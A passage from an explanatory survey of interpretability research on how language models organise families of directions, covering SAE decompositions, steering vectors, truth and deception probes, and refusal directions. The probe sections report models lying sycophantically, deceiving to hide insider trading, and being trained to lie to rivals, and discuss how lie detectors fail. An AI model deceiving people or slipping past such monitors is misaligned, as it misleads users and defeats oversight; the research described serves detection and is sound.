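This mostly failed on the 79 general relations. The network beat guessing the most common answer on 15 of the 20 held-out relations, but that guess is rarely right when nearly every subject has a different answer. It also beat the Jacobian decoder on 12, although that decoder had examples of the relation to work from. The network succeeded only when the training set included a relation so similar that the decoders for the two relations were practically interchangeable. So it could pick an existing property for a new relation but could not combine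 properties to make a new one.

Results were much better on arithmetic. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", again holding out a quarter. Mean accuracy was 0.96 on the held-out relations and 0.99 on those used for training. When random vectors replaced the relation vectors, the network still memorised its training facts but did far worse on held-out ones, so it had been using information in the relation vectors about the number being added or subtracted.

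A skeptic could reasonably say that this is not strong support for reusable parts. One number determines each of these relations, and a held-out relation such as "plus 7" usually had a neighbour, "plus 6" or "plus 8", in the training set. The network may have learned to interpolate along a line, which fits the view that a few axes organise a family at least as well as it fits the view that a family is built from parts.

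### Breaking SAE features into smaller features

SAE features are a natural place to look for reusable parts, because a single SAE provides tens of thousands of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took an SAE with 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 small and trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild its feature directions. This meta-SAE had 2,304 parts and used about four of them per feature.

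| Feature | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The parts accounted for 55% of the variance of the feature directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector's squared length. The true baseline is higher, because a dictionary trained on random vectors would do somewhat better and real features are not spread evenly, but 55% is still a lot for four parts. The remaining 45% may contain much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

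To check that the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues had a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and pick the feature out of five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random features, and because each part's description was based partly on the features that contain it. But an average part occurs in about 85 features, so no single feature could have influenced its description much.

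It is harder to tell whether GPT-2 itself combines these parts or whether the SAE does. Leask and colleagues explain how SAE training could produce combinations, using an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six features would learn one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, and then needs only one. SAE training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours a "blue square" feature even if the network represents blue and square separately.

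Their results fit this explanation. The parts found by the meta-SAE were similar to the features of an ordinary 3,072-feature SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the parts with the most similar features from such smaller SAEs made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The shared structure among large-SAE features is therefore real, but some of it exists because SAE training combined simpler features.

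Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent such combinations by training both SAEs together. For each feature direction d and its reconstruction d̂ from the meta-SAE's parts, the main SAE pays a penalty of

exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

The penalty is close to 1 when a few shared parts can rebuild the feature and close to 0 when they can't, and σ controls how quickly it falls. Training alternates between the main SAE, which moves its features away from the parts, and the meta-SAE, which finds new parts.

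In GPT-2 large, features became less likely to be active on the same tokens, with an average correlation 7.5% lower than in an SAE trained alone. An automatic score of how well a short description predicts a feature's activity rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error was 9.3% larger. The gains were small. Only 51.6% of the matched features had a higher score, and the strongest penalty made features overlap more. Results for Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but its SAEs had not finished training.

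In some of Levinson's other examples, one feature covers unrelated meanings, whereas the Einstein feature is active for one thing with several properties. An ordinary SAE had a single feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training gave each sense its own feature. In Gemma, "cookies" split into baked cookies and browser cookies. Separating unrelated meanings is clearly useful, although both new "too" features scored lower on the automatic test than the original. Splitting a feature like the Einstein one may not be useful, and Levinson accepts that a dictionary might reasonably keep an entry for Einstein.

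### Taking one steering vector apart

A difference-in-means vector is an average over many texts, so it may contain parts that occur in only some of them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, developed a method called Steering Vector Dissection to recover them. Their main example is a vector for biomedical text, built from medical research questions and answers on one side and general instructions and responses on the other. The method

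- pairs each token's activation from the biomedical texts with the most similar activation from the general ones, and subtracts the second from the first;
- trains an SAE with only 16 parts on these differences, using about four per difference;
- steers the model with each part separately and has a language model describe the effect;
- keeps the parts that have a clear, relevant and distinct effect.

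They left out centering and the SAE's usual constant, so every difference is approximately a sum of parts with positive weights. The SAE could also rebuild the ordinary difference-in-means vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals.

Three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the four parts that passed the filter covered cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, research studies, and diseases. Steering with the full vector instead produced an unpredictable mixture of all four topics.

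To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered responses to 128 ordinary instructions and had a language model name the concept that steering had added to each one. The score is the average cosine similarity between those names, converted to vectors by a text embedding model, so it is high when a direction always adds the same concept. They repeated the procedure with two alternatives to the SAE, the top 16 singular vectors of the same differences (in both directions) and 16 differences picked at random. Here are the biomedical results, with the number of directions that passed the filter in parentheses:

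| Model and depth | Full vector | SAE parts | Singular vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, halfway | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

The SAE parts are much more consistent than the full vector, partly because the filter removes directions with inconsistent effects. Random differences that passed the same filter also tended to be more consistent than the full vector. The SAE's clearer advantage is that more of its directions were usable. Across these four cases and four more based on safe and unsafe answers, 36 SAE parts passed the filter, compared with 13 random differences.

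The comparison with singular vectors matters more, because they are axes, found by the same linear algebra as principal components. They were more consistent than the SAE parts in three of the four biomedical cases. By this measure, parts describe the differences no better than axes do. A gap between the two methods appeared only when Hiramatsu and colleagues allowed more directions. In one of the cases based on safety, going from 16 to 128 directions raised the number of usable SAE parts from 7 to 33 and made their meanings more specific, while the number of usable singular vectors rose only from 7 to 11.

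Breaking down the vector for unsafe answers also revealed unexpected parts associated with declining a request. These parts help explain why steering with the whole vector had little effect in most cases.

### Whether the parts are unique

The argument that a family is built from reusable parts would be much stronger if different methods, or different runs of one method, always found the same parts. A vector for "Einstein" has many decompositions, and only some of them could correspond to anything the model uses.

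The tensor network's eight core matrices cannot be unique. Any two of them, G₁ and G₂, can be replaced by G₁ + G₂ and G₁ − G₂ without changing any decoder, provided the weights in the relation leg are adjusted to compensate. The network can therefore show that eight matrices are enough, but not which eight. The names of the properties come only from the cross-evaluation table.

Sparsity removes some of this freedom, because most such replacements would require more parts per member, but it doesn't determine how many parts there are. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer and found that 657 of the 1,536 features in one had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768 features. For example, the smaller SAE had no feature for the phrase "make sure". Larger SAEs add new information but also combine old features, so no size gives a list that is both complete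 and free of combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

Hiramatsu and colleagues likewise don't claim that their parts are the only possible ones. With a different random seed, the same broad subjects appeared again, but the numbers of biomedical parts that passed the filter changed from 4, 4, 2 and 4 to 6, 6, 3 and 4. The singular vectors gave another set of meanings.

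*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) works out when a unique answer does exist. Its method also trains on differences between activations. The two texts in a pair may differ in several concepts at once, and nobody has to label which. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three properties and share two. The autoencoder has to rebuild each difference while keeping the average number of active parts below a limit.

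They prove that the parts it finds are the true concepts, except for their order and scale, under these conditions:

- The model represents concepts linearly, and the directions of the concepts that vary are independent of each other. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The differences between texts are varied enough to involve all of those directions, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.
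- For any one concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must, taken together, include changes in every other concept.

The last condition matters most in practice. For example, if only colour, texture and shape vary, the condition holds when some pairs change colour and texture, some texture and shape, and some colour and shape, even though no pair changes just one property. If colour and texture always change together, the condition fails, and no amount of data would separate them. The proof works because mixing the true concepts would force the autoencoder to use more parts on average than the limit allows.

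The guarantee assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many parts as there are varying concepts and that the limit equals the true average number of changes. Nobody knows either number for real text. The guarantee also probably doesn't apply to the biomedical differences of Hiramatsu and colleagues, because whatever separates medical text from general text changes in all their pairs and so never stays fixed while the other concepts vary.

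Joshi and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 2B by matching the learned parts to known concepts and averaging the correlations. An average of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Large public SAE | Linear probe (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word lists, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
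| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method has a large advantage on artificial data with correlated concepts, which ordinary SAEs tend to merge. On real text the advantage is small, and a probe with access to the labels usually does much better. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more parts than there were varying concepts, it recovered the concepts substantially less well, but steering with the parts became more accurate. A part can therefore help with steering without being one of the model's own concepts, much as different steering vectors can have the same effect.

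## The view that general and specific directions coexist: truth probes and refusal vectors

A family may have one direction common to all its members and others that belong to only one or a few of them. Researchers came to this view through a dispute over whether a language model has a single direction separating true statements from false ones, whatever the subject, or a different direction for each kind of truth.

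### One truth direction or many

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a small network could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could too. But Levinstein and Herrmann soon reported that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Other researchers found that probes trained for one task worked poorly on others, and that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Some concluded that models represent several distinct notions of truth.

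In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why truth probes fail on negated statements. They found one direction that separates true statements from false ones, whether affirmative or negated, and another that does so with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, and adding negated statements to the training data separates the directions. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

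In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right. They propose that truth directions range from fully general to fully specific, with many in between that work in only some domains.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
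- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C);
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical (whether an action is wrong).

The language model Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, which came from an existing dataset. Half were false, and the false ones varied in form so that a probe could not identify them just by detecting the word "not".

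Two more datasets cover lying. For sycophantic lying, the model answered multiple-choice science questions, then answered them again after a user with impressive credentials suggested an answer. Switching from its original answer to the user's counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. They also used three earlier tests in which a model has a reason to deceive, for example to hide insider trading.

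Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes for any of the five truth types worked well on the other four and on some of the earlier tests, but scored only about 0.55, barely above chance, on the two new kinds of lying. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, which is below chance (0 would mean that the ranking is exactly reversed). But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as that domain's best probe.

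The failure on sycophancy may be at least partly due to the model changing its mind. If a model defers to a physics professor because it now believes the professor's answer, it isn't lying and a truth probe shouldn't react. Consistent with this, the model deferred more often when it was less confident in its original answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only confident answers or only correct ones, but the model could still have changed its mind in those cases.

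### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

Bürger's two directions show how transfer can fail even when a perfect shared direction exists. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with these invented values:

| Statement | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 3 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −3 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −3 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 3 |

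A difference-in-means probe for affirmative statements points along (1, 3), because the second coordinate separates those statements best. It gives true negated statements a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8 and false ones +8, so it misclassifies all of them. The probe for negated statements points along (1, −3) and fails on affirmative ones in the same way. When a probe is trained on both kinds of statement, the second coordinate cancels, and the resulting probe, (1, 0), classifies every statement correctly.

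Successful transfer is also easy to misread. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model, and it detected lies about science and history perfectly. But Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the prompt rather than the lying, because every lie followed the same role-play prompt and every honest answer followed a short direct question.

The success of joint training doesn't settle whether the model has a general truth direction. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, enough for a probe to add up a separate direction for each domain. If the direction for logical truth doesn't respond to fictional statements, and the direction for fictional truth doesn't respond to logical ones, their sum detects both kinds of truth even though the model represents nothing common to them. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. It would help to train a probe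 on all but one domain and test it on the one left out. Their closest test used a probe trained on four of the truth types together, which reached only 0.62 on sycophantic lying.

### Comparing probes with the Mahalanobis cosine

The argument that truth directions are nearly perpendicular relied on the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions alike. Ying and colleagues replace it with a Mahalanobis cosine:

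cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) again. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Now suppose that in the test data the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and that the two are uncorrelated. Then

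- the numerator is 1 × 100 × 1 + 3 × 0.01 × (−3) = 99.91;
- each of the two expressions under a root is 100 + 9 × 0.01 = 100.09;
- the Mahalanobis cosine is 99.91/100.09 = 0.998.

The probes differ only along a coordinate that hardly varies, so they rank texts in nearly the same order. When the test data are the affirmative statements from the table, the same two probes have a Mahalanobis cosine of −1, and transfer is exactly reversed. Whether two probes agree therefore depends on the data as well as on the probes.

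Llama's activations vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions, and noise in the thousands of others hides real agreement between probes. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs between which probes transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%.

This result is a little less remarkable than it sounds, because the numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the expression the correlation between those scores. If the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. Computing the correlation also requires labelled examples from the test domain to train that probe, so it can't predict whether a detector will catch a kind of lie for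 which nobody has collected examples. But the result does show that a near-zero ordinary cosine is poor evidence against a shared direction. The measure also avoids the problem with units that Yao and colleagues raised, because rescaling a coordinate changes the weights and the covariance in ways that cancel.

### Stratified INLP

To find the general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in layers, a procedure they call Stratified INLP:

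1. Run INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, on all the domains together. This yields the general directions.
2. With those gone, do the same for groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional types. This yields directions that only the group shares.
3. With those gone too, train probes on one domain at a time.

The first general direction alone had an accuracy between 0.85 (logical statements) and 1.00 (insider trading), and the next few were also accurate in every domain. The directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere. This lack of transfer is expected, because the earlier steps remove whatever the domains share. It is more interesting that accurate directions remain after the removal of 14 shared directions according to the text, or up to 22 according to the figures.

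It's less clear that the remaining specific directions represent kinds of truth. A direction that works only for the fictional statements could reflect how Gemini writes false sentences about novels. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain such quirks. Building each domain's dataset twice, with different authors, would show which specific directions don't depend on who wrote the statements.

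Ying and colleagues used a different method to look for directions of intermediate generality. They erased one truth type with LEACE, which removes in one step everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label, and then retrained the other probes. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly in its own domain but now transferred to only some of the others. They then fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This looks more like the reusable parts of relation decoders than like one general direction plus a specific one for each domain.

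### Steering and post-training

Detecting truth is one thing and changing what a model says is another. Ying and colleagues tested steering on 1,024 factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, so those odds fell by about 7%. The effective directions made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but had a larger effect on the wrong one.

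These effects are small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test also favors the specific directions, since most of them came from factual statements and the questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one, so being specific is not enough. It would be fairer to steer against sycophancy as well and see whether the ranking reverses.

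Post-training also seems to move the direction for sycophantic lying away from those for other falsehoods. A probe trained on four truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions were also less similar in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same change, but only when Ying and colleagues regularised the probes more strongly. They suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the shift and the sycophancy could equally both be effects of training a model to please its users.

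### Truth or obedience

A probe learns whatever separates its training labels, and in most training data truth is correlated with other properties. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolates this problem with a game in which the model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival, then fitted a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUC of 0.006.

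With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training labels don't determine which of them the probe learns. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe for the prescribed answer would score close to 0 as a truth probe even if the truth were still perfectly readable. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the truth was still readable. A score near 0 from the first probe is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide it.

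That probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states the bit outright. Jayabahu partly addresses the possibility of a stored copy with a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that version, a probe on an instructed Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so it wasn't reading a word copied from the prompt.

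When many probes are compared, variation from refitting can look like a set of very different truth representations. Refitting caused most of the variation in a further experiment by Jayabahu, which used 14 different instructions to tell Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals and refitted the probe on allies for each one. The refitted probes' AUCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, fitted once under a reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfect on allies, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the single probe scored 0.986.

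The same problem affects published lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They paired each character's false answer with the true answer that the same model gives as an ordinary assistant. A probe can tell these apart by detecting the character's prompt, so they also placed both answers after that prompt. Three more tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and only the false answer follows this rule.

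These are the AUCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and for a new one:

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer is unlikely | Character believes the falsehood | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
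| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, all four earlier probes score the false answer as more truthful because it follows the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and a third of the examples included an instruction to answer wrongly. They designed this data to separate truth from obedience and likelihood, so the probe's perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising. The result with the characters is more impressive, because no characters appeared in training. Other confounders must exist, though, because in Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17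 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Three simple topics were enough to train a probe that transfers widely, provided that truth and obedience did not always coincide in the training data. Some failures of transfer between "domains" in the spectrum of Ying and colleagues may therefore occur because the probes did not separate truth from something else, rather than because there are different kinds of truth.

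The studies also use conflicting labels. When a prompt asks for falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, while von Klinski and colleagues count the false one. A probe that fits the first definition in every domain can't be tracking literal truth. It must track something like honesty toward the user, which is close to the obedience that von Klinski and colleagues set out to eliminate. Both probes work, so models seem to have a general direction for each definition, though neither group tested its probe on the other's data.

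### Families of deception probes

Deception probes are usually meant to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. To train one, researchers commonly have the model read the same factual sentence after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the sentence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that the wording of those instructions mattered most. Across 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

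The facts mattered strikingly little, though such percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs but tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model.

Sixteen of the pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, forgery or white lies. To see whether these 16 probes detect different things, Natarajan and colleagues correlated their scores over all the test texts, which is equivalent to computing their Mahalanobis cosines. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, formed a tight group with an average correlation of 0.85. Two looser groups averaged 0.53 and 0.59, and the counterfeiting probe belonged to no group, so the 16 probes perhaps detect only four different things.

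They then compared three ways of choosing a probe for ten deception datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| The standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| The best of the targeted probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is too high because the researchers used the test results to pick the best probes. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, the same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the advantage is real. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less reliably. On texts written to show one type, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases.

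Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to specific threats instead of looking for a universal detector. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because every candidate universal detector came from a single instruction pair. They would need to train one probe on many pairs at once, as Ying and colleagues did with domains, before rejecting the idea. One of their examples also looks more like a confounder than a separate type of deception. In a scenario where the model speaks for Boeing and has instructions to protect the company, it gave a truthful answer that went against its instructions, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

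When models deceive in real use, they mostly do so without being instructed to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B when it was ordered to deceive and when a scenario gave it a reason to. Measured over the model's response, the directions for the two situations had a cosine of 0.52 for making things up and 0.44 for leaving things out, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. This partial overlap is consistent with each direction combining a general component with one specific to its situation.

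Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception (an AUC of 0.999), but the best transfer the other way reached 0.918. When the probes also had to name the type of deception, those trained on instructed deception recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The instructed direction was mostly better for steering. Adding it raised fabrication in the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 on a 100-point scale, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction did slightly better, 88 against 76. These results come from one model, but they are consistent with Ying and colleagues' conclusion that the best direction for detection may not be the best for steering. Jayabahu also found this at one layer of an instructed Gemma, where the probe fitted on allies and rivals detected the truth better but changed the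 answers less than the probe fitted on allies alone.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Research on refusal has followed a similar course. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding a single direction could make a chat model refuse even harmless requests. The next year, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can control refusal, and that together they form what the team calls concept cones.

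*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) builds 11 refusal directions that cover far more than dangerous requests. They also cover requests that are incomplete, ask for a drawing the model can't make, or treat the model as a person with a body. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should refuse and on 32 harmless ones.

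In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions built from different samples of the same category had cosine similarities of at least 0.95, while those for different categories were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and assistance with crimes were the closest, at 0.92. Those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Clustering produced two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are impossible or unclear.

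Joad and colleagues did not center these vectors. Their published cosines imply that the average of the 11 directions accounts for 59% of their total squared length, and that each direction's cosine with that average is between 0.57 and 0.96. Subtracting the average makes the contrast between the groups much sharper. The cosine between the directions for crimes and incomplete requests, for example, falls from 0.40 to −0.46. Some of the shared component comes from how the directions were built, because ten of the 11 use the same pool of harmless prompts.

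Steering with any of these directions makes the model refuse more of everything. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, all 11 produced refusals to nearly every prompt, which can't reveal much about differences between directions. Lower strengths are more informative:

| Steering direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
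|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treats the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Incomplete request | 60 | 94% | 47% |
| Assistance with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |

At equal strength, the directions give very different results, but doubling the strength of the direction for personal questions gives almost the same pair of numbers as the direction for crimes. The directions seem to produce roughly the same trade-off, but at different strengths. A large shared component would explain this, since adding any of the 11 vectors also adds some of their average.

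The rest of each vector affects the wording. When Gemma was steered with the direction for personal questions, it always cited its own limits, often mentioning that it is only an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, it mostly responded that it didn't understand. The pattern is weaker in other models. When Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were steered with the direction for personal questions, the most common reason for refusing was safety in both.

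To test whether a refusal's wording only follows the topics of the prompts used to derive a direction, Joad and colleagues rewrote those prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping their topics. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Turning them into unclear requests had no such effect (14 before, 11 after). The directions therefore reflect the reason for refusing to some extent, not only the topic.

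Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to explain why distinct refusal directions have similar effects. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and took the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. They call these a shared core, with a longer tail of features for particular subjects and styles.

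An overlap of nearly 90% is suspiciously high for directions with cosines around 0.5. Only a small fraction of an autoencoder's features is active at any one token, and Joad and colleagues read just one token per prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features differ between the two sets of prompts, the rest of each list is filled with features that don't differ, and these could easily be the same in every list. Shuffling prompts between the refused and harmless sets would show how much overlap arises this way. Their steering experiment with only the ten highest-ranked features per category is more convincing. It also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

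## The view that the structure comes from the training text

Refusal vectors overlap partly because researchers built them from overlapping prompts. Some researchers suspect that whole families of vectors similarly share structure because they all reflect the training text. People write "scream" near "terrified" and "ring" (in the algebraic sense) near "field". A language model learns by predicting such text, so its activations will partly reflect which words appear together. If a method that only counts words yields the same axes, then finding those axes in a family of vectors tells us mostly about the text, and little that is specific to the model.

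This view would also explain why different models have similar structure. The models train on much the same text, and researchers usually build the vectors from the same stories. Scherbakov and colleagues found that 1,036 concepts had almost the same arrangement in three model families, and they attribute this shared geometry to the contrasts in their stories rather than to any one model, layer or prompt format.

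### Why the months form a circle

The theory is most precise for time and place. Language models tend to represent the months as points around a circle and historical years along a curve, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from their activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three patterns from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

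Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. Then

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

is zero when the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Word2vec, a word-embedding method from 2013, learns vectors whose dot products approximate the entries of M. The shape of a group of word vectors therefore depends on the eigenvectors of M, the vectors v for which Mv is just v multiplied by a number λ (the eigenvalue).

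Karkada and colleagues assume that M_ij for two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and March co-occur as strongly as June and August. Month co-occurrences in Wikipedia fit this assumption well. The circle follows from it in four steps.

1. Write c(g) for the entry of M at a gap of g months. Because December wraps around to January, each row of the 12 × 12 table is the previous row shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.
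2. Take the vector whose entry for month j is cos(30° × j), one full wave per year. Multiplying it by M gives, for month i, the sum of c(g) × cos(30° × (i + g)) over all gaps. Gaps of +g and −g have the same c, so the sine terms cancel and leave cos(30° × i) times a constant λ, the sum of c(g) × cos(30° × g). The cosine wave is an eigenvector.
3. The same argument works for sin(30° × j), with the same λ.
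4. Month i therefore has the coordinates √(λ/6) × cos(30° × i) and √(λ/6) × sin(30° × i), which put the twelve months on a circle in calendar order.

A constant vector is also an eigenvector, but centering removes it. The remaining eigenvectors are faster waves, with two or more cycles per year, and they account for less of the variance when c falls off smoothly. Suppose, for example, that c is 1 for a month with itself and 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 at gaps of one to six months (invented numbers). The circle accounts for 56% of the variance and the next pair of waves for 17%. Principal component analysis of these twelve vectors would therefore show two dominant axes, even though the only input was a table of which months people mention together.

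Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning implies that they form an open curve instead of a circle. It also implies that the leading components for places vary slowly across the map, which is why a linear probe can recover coordinates from just a few of them.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors computed from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Both had the predicted circle for months and curve for years. In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, and the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because people write about them disproportionately. In Gemma, the rest of the prompt makes clear which "May" is meant, and the distortion fades over the layers. The theory gets the relative sizes of the components right but usually gets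 their absolute sizes wrong.

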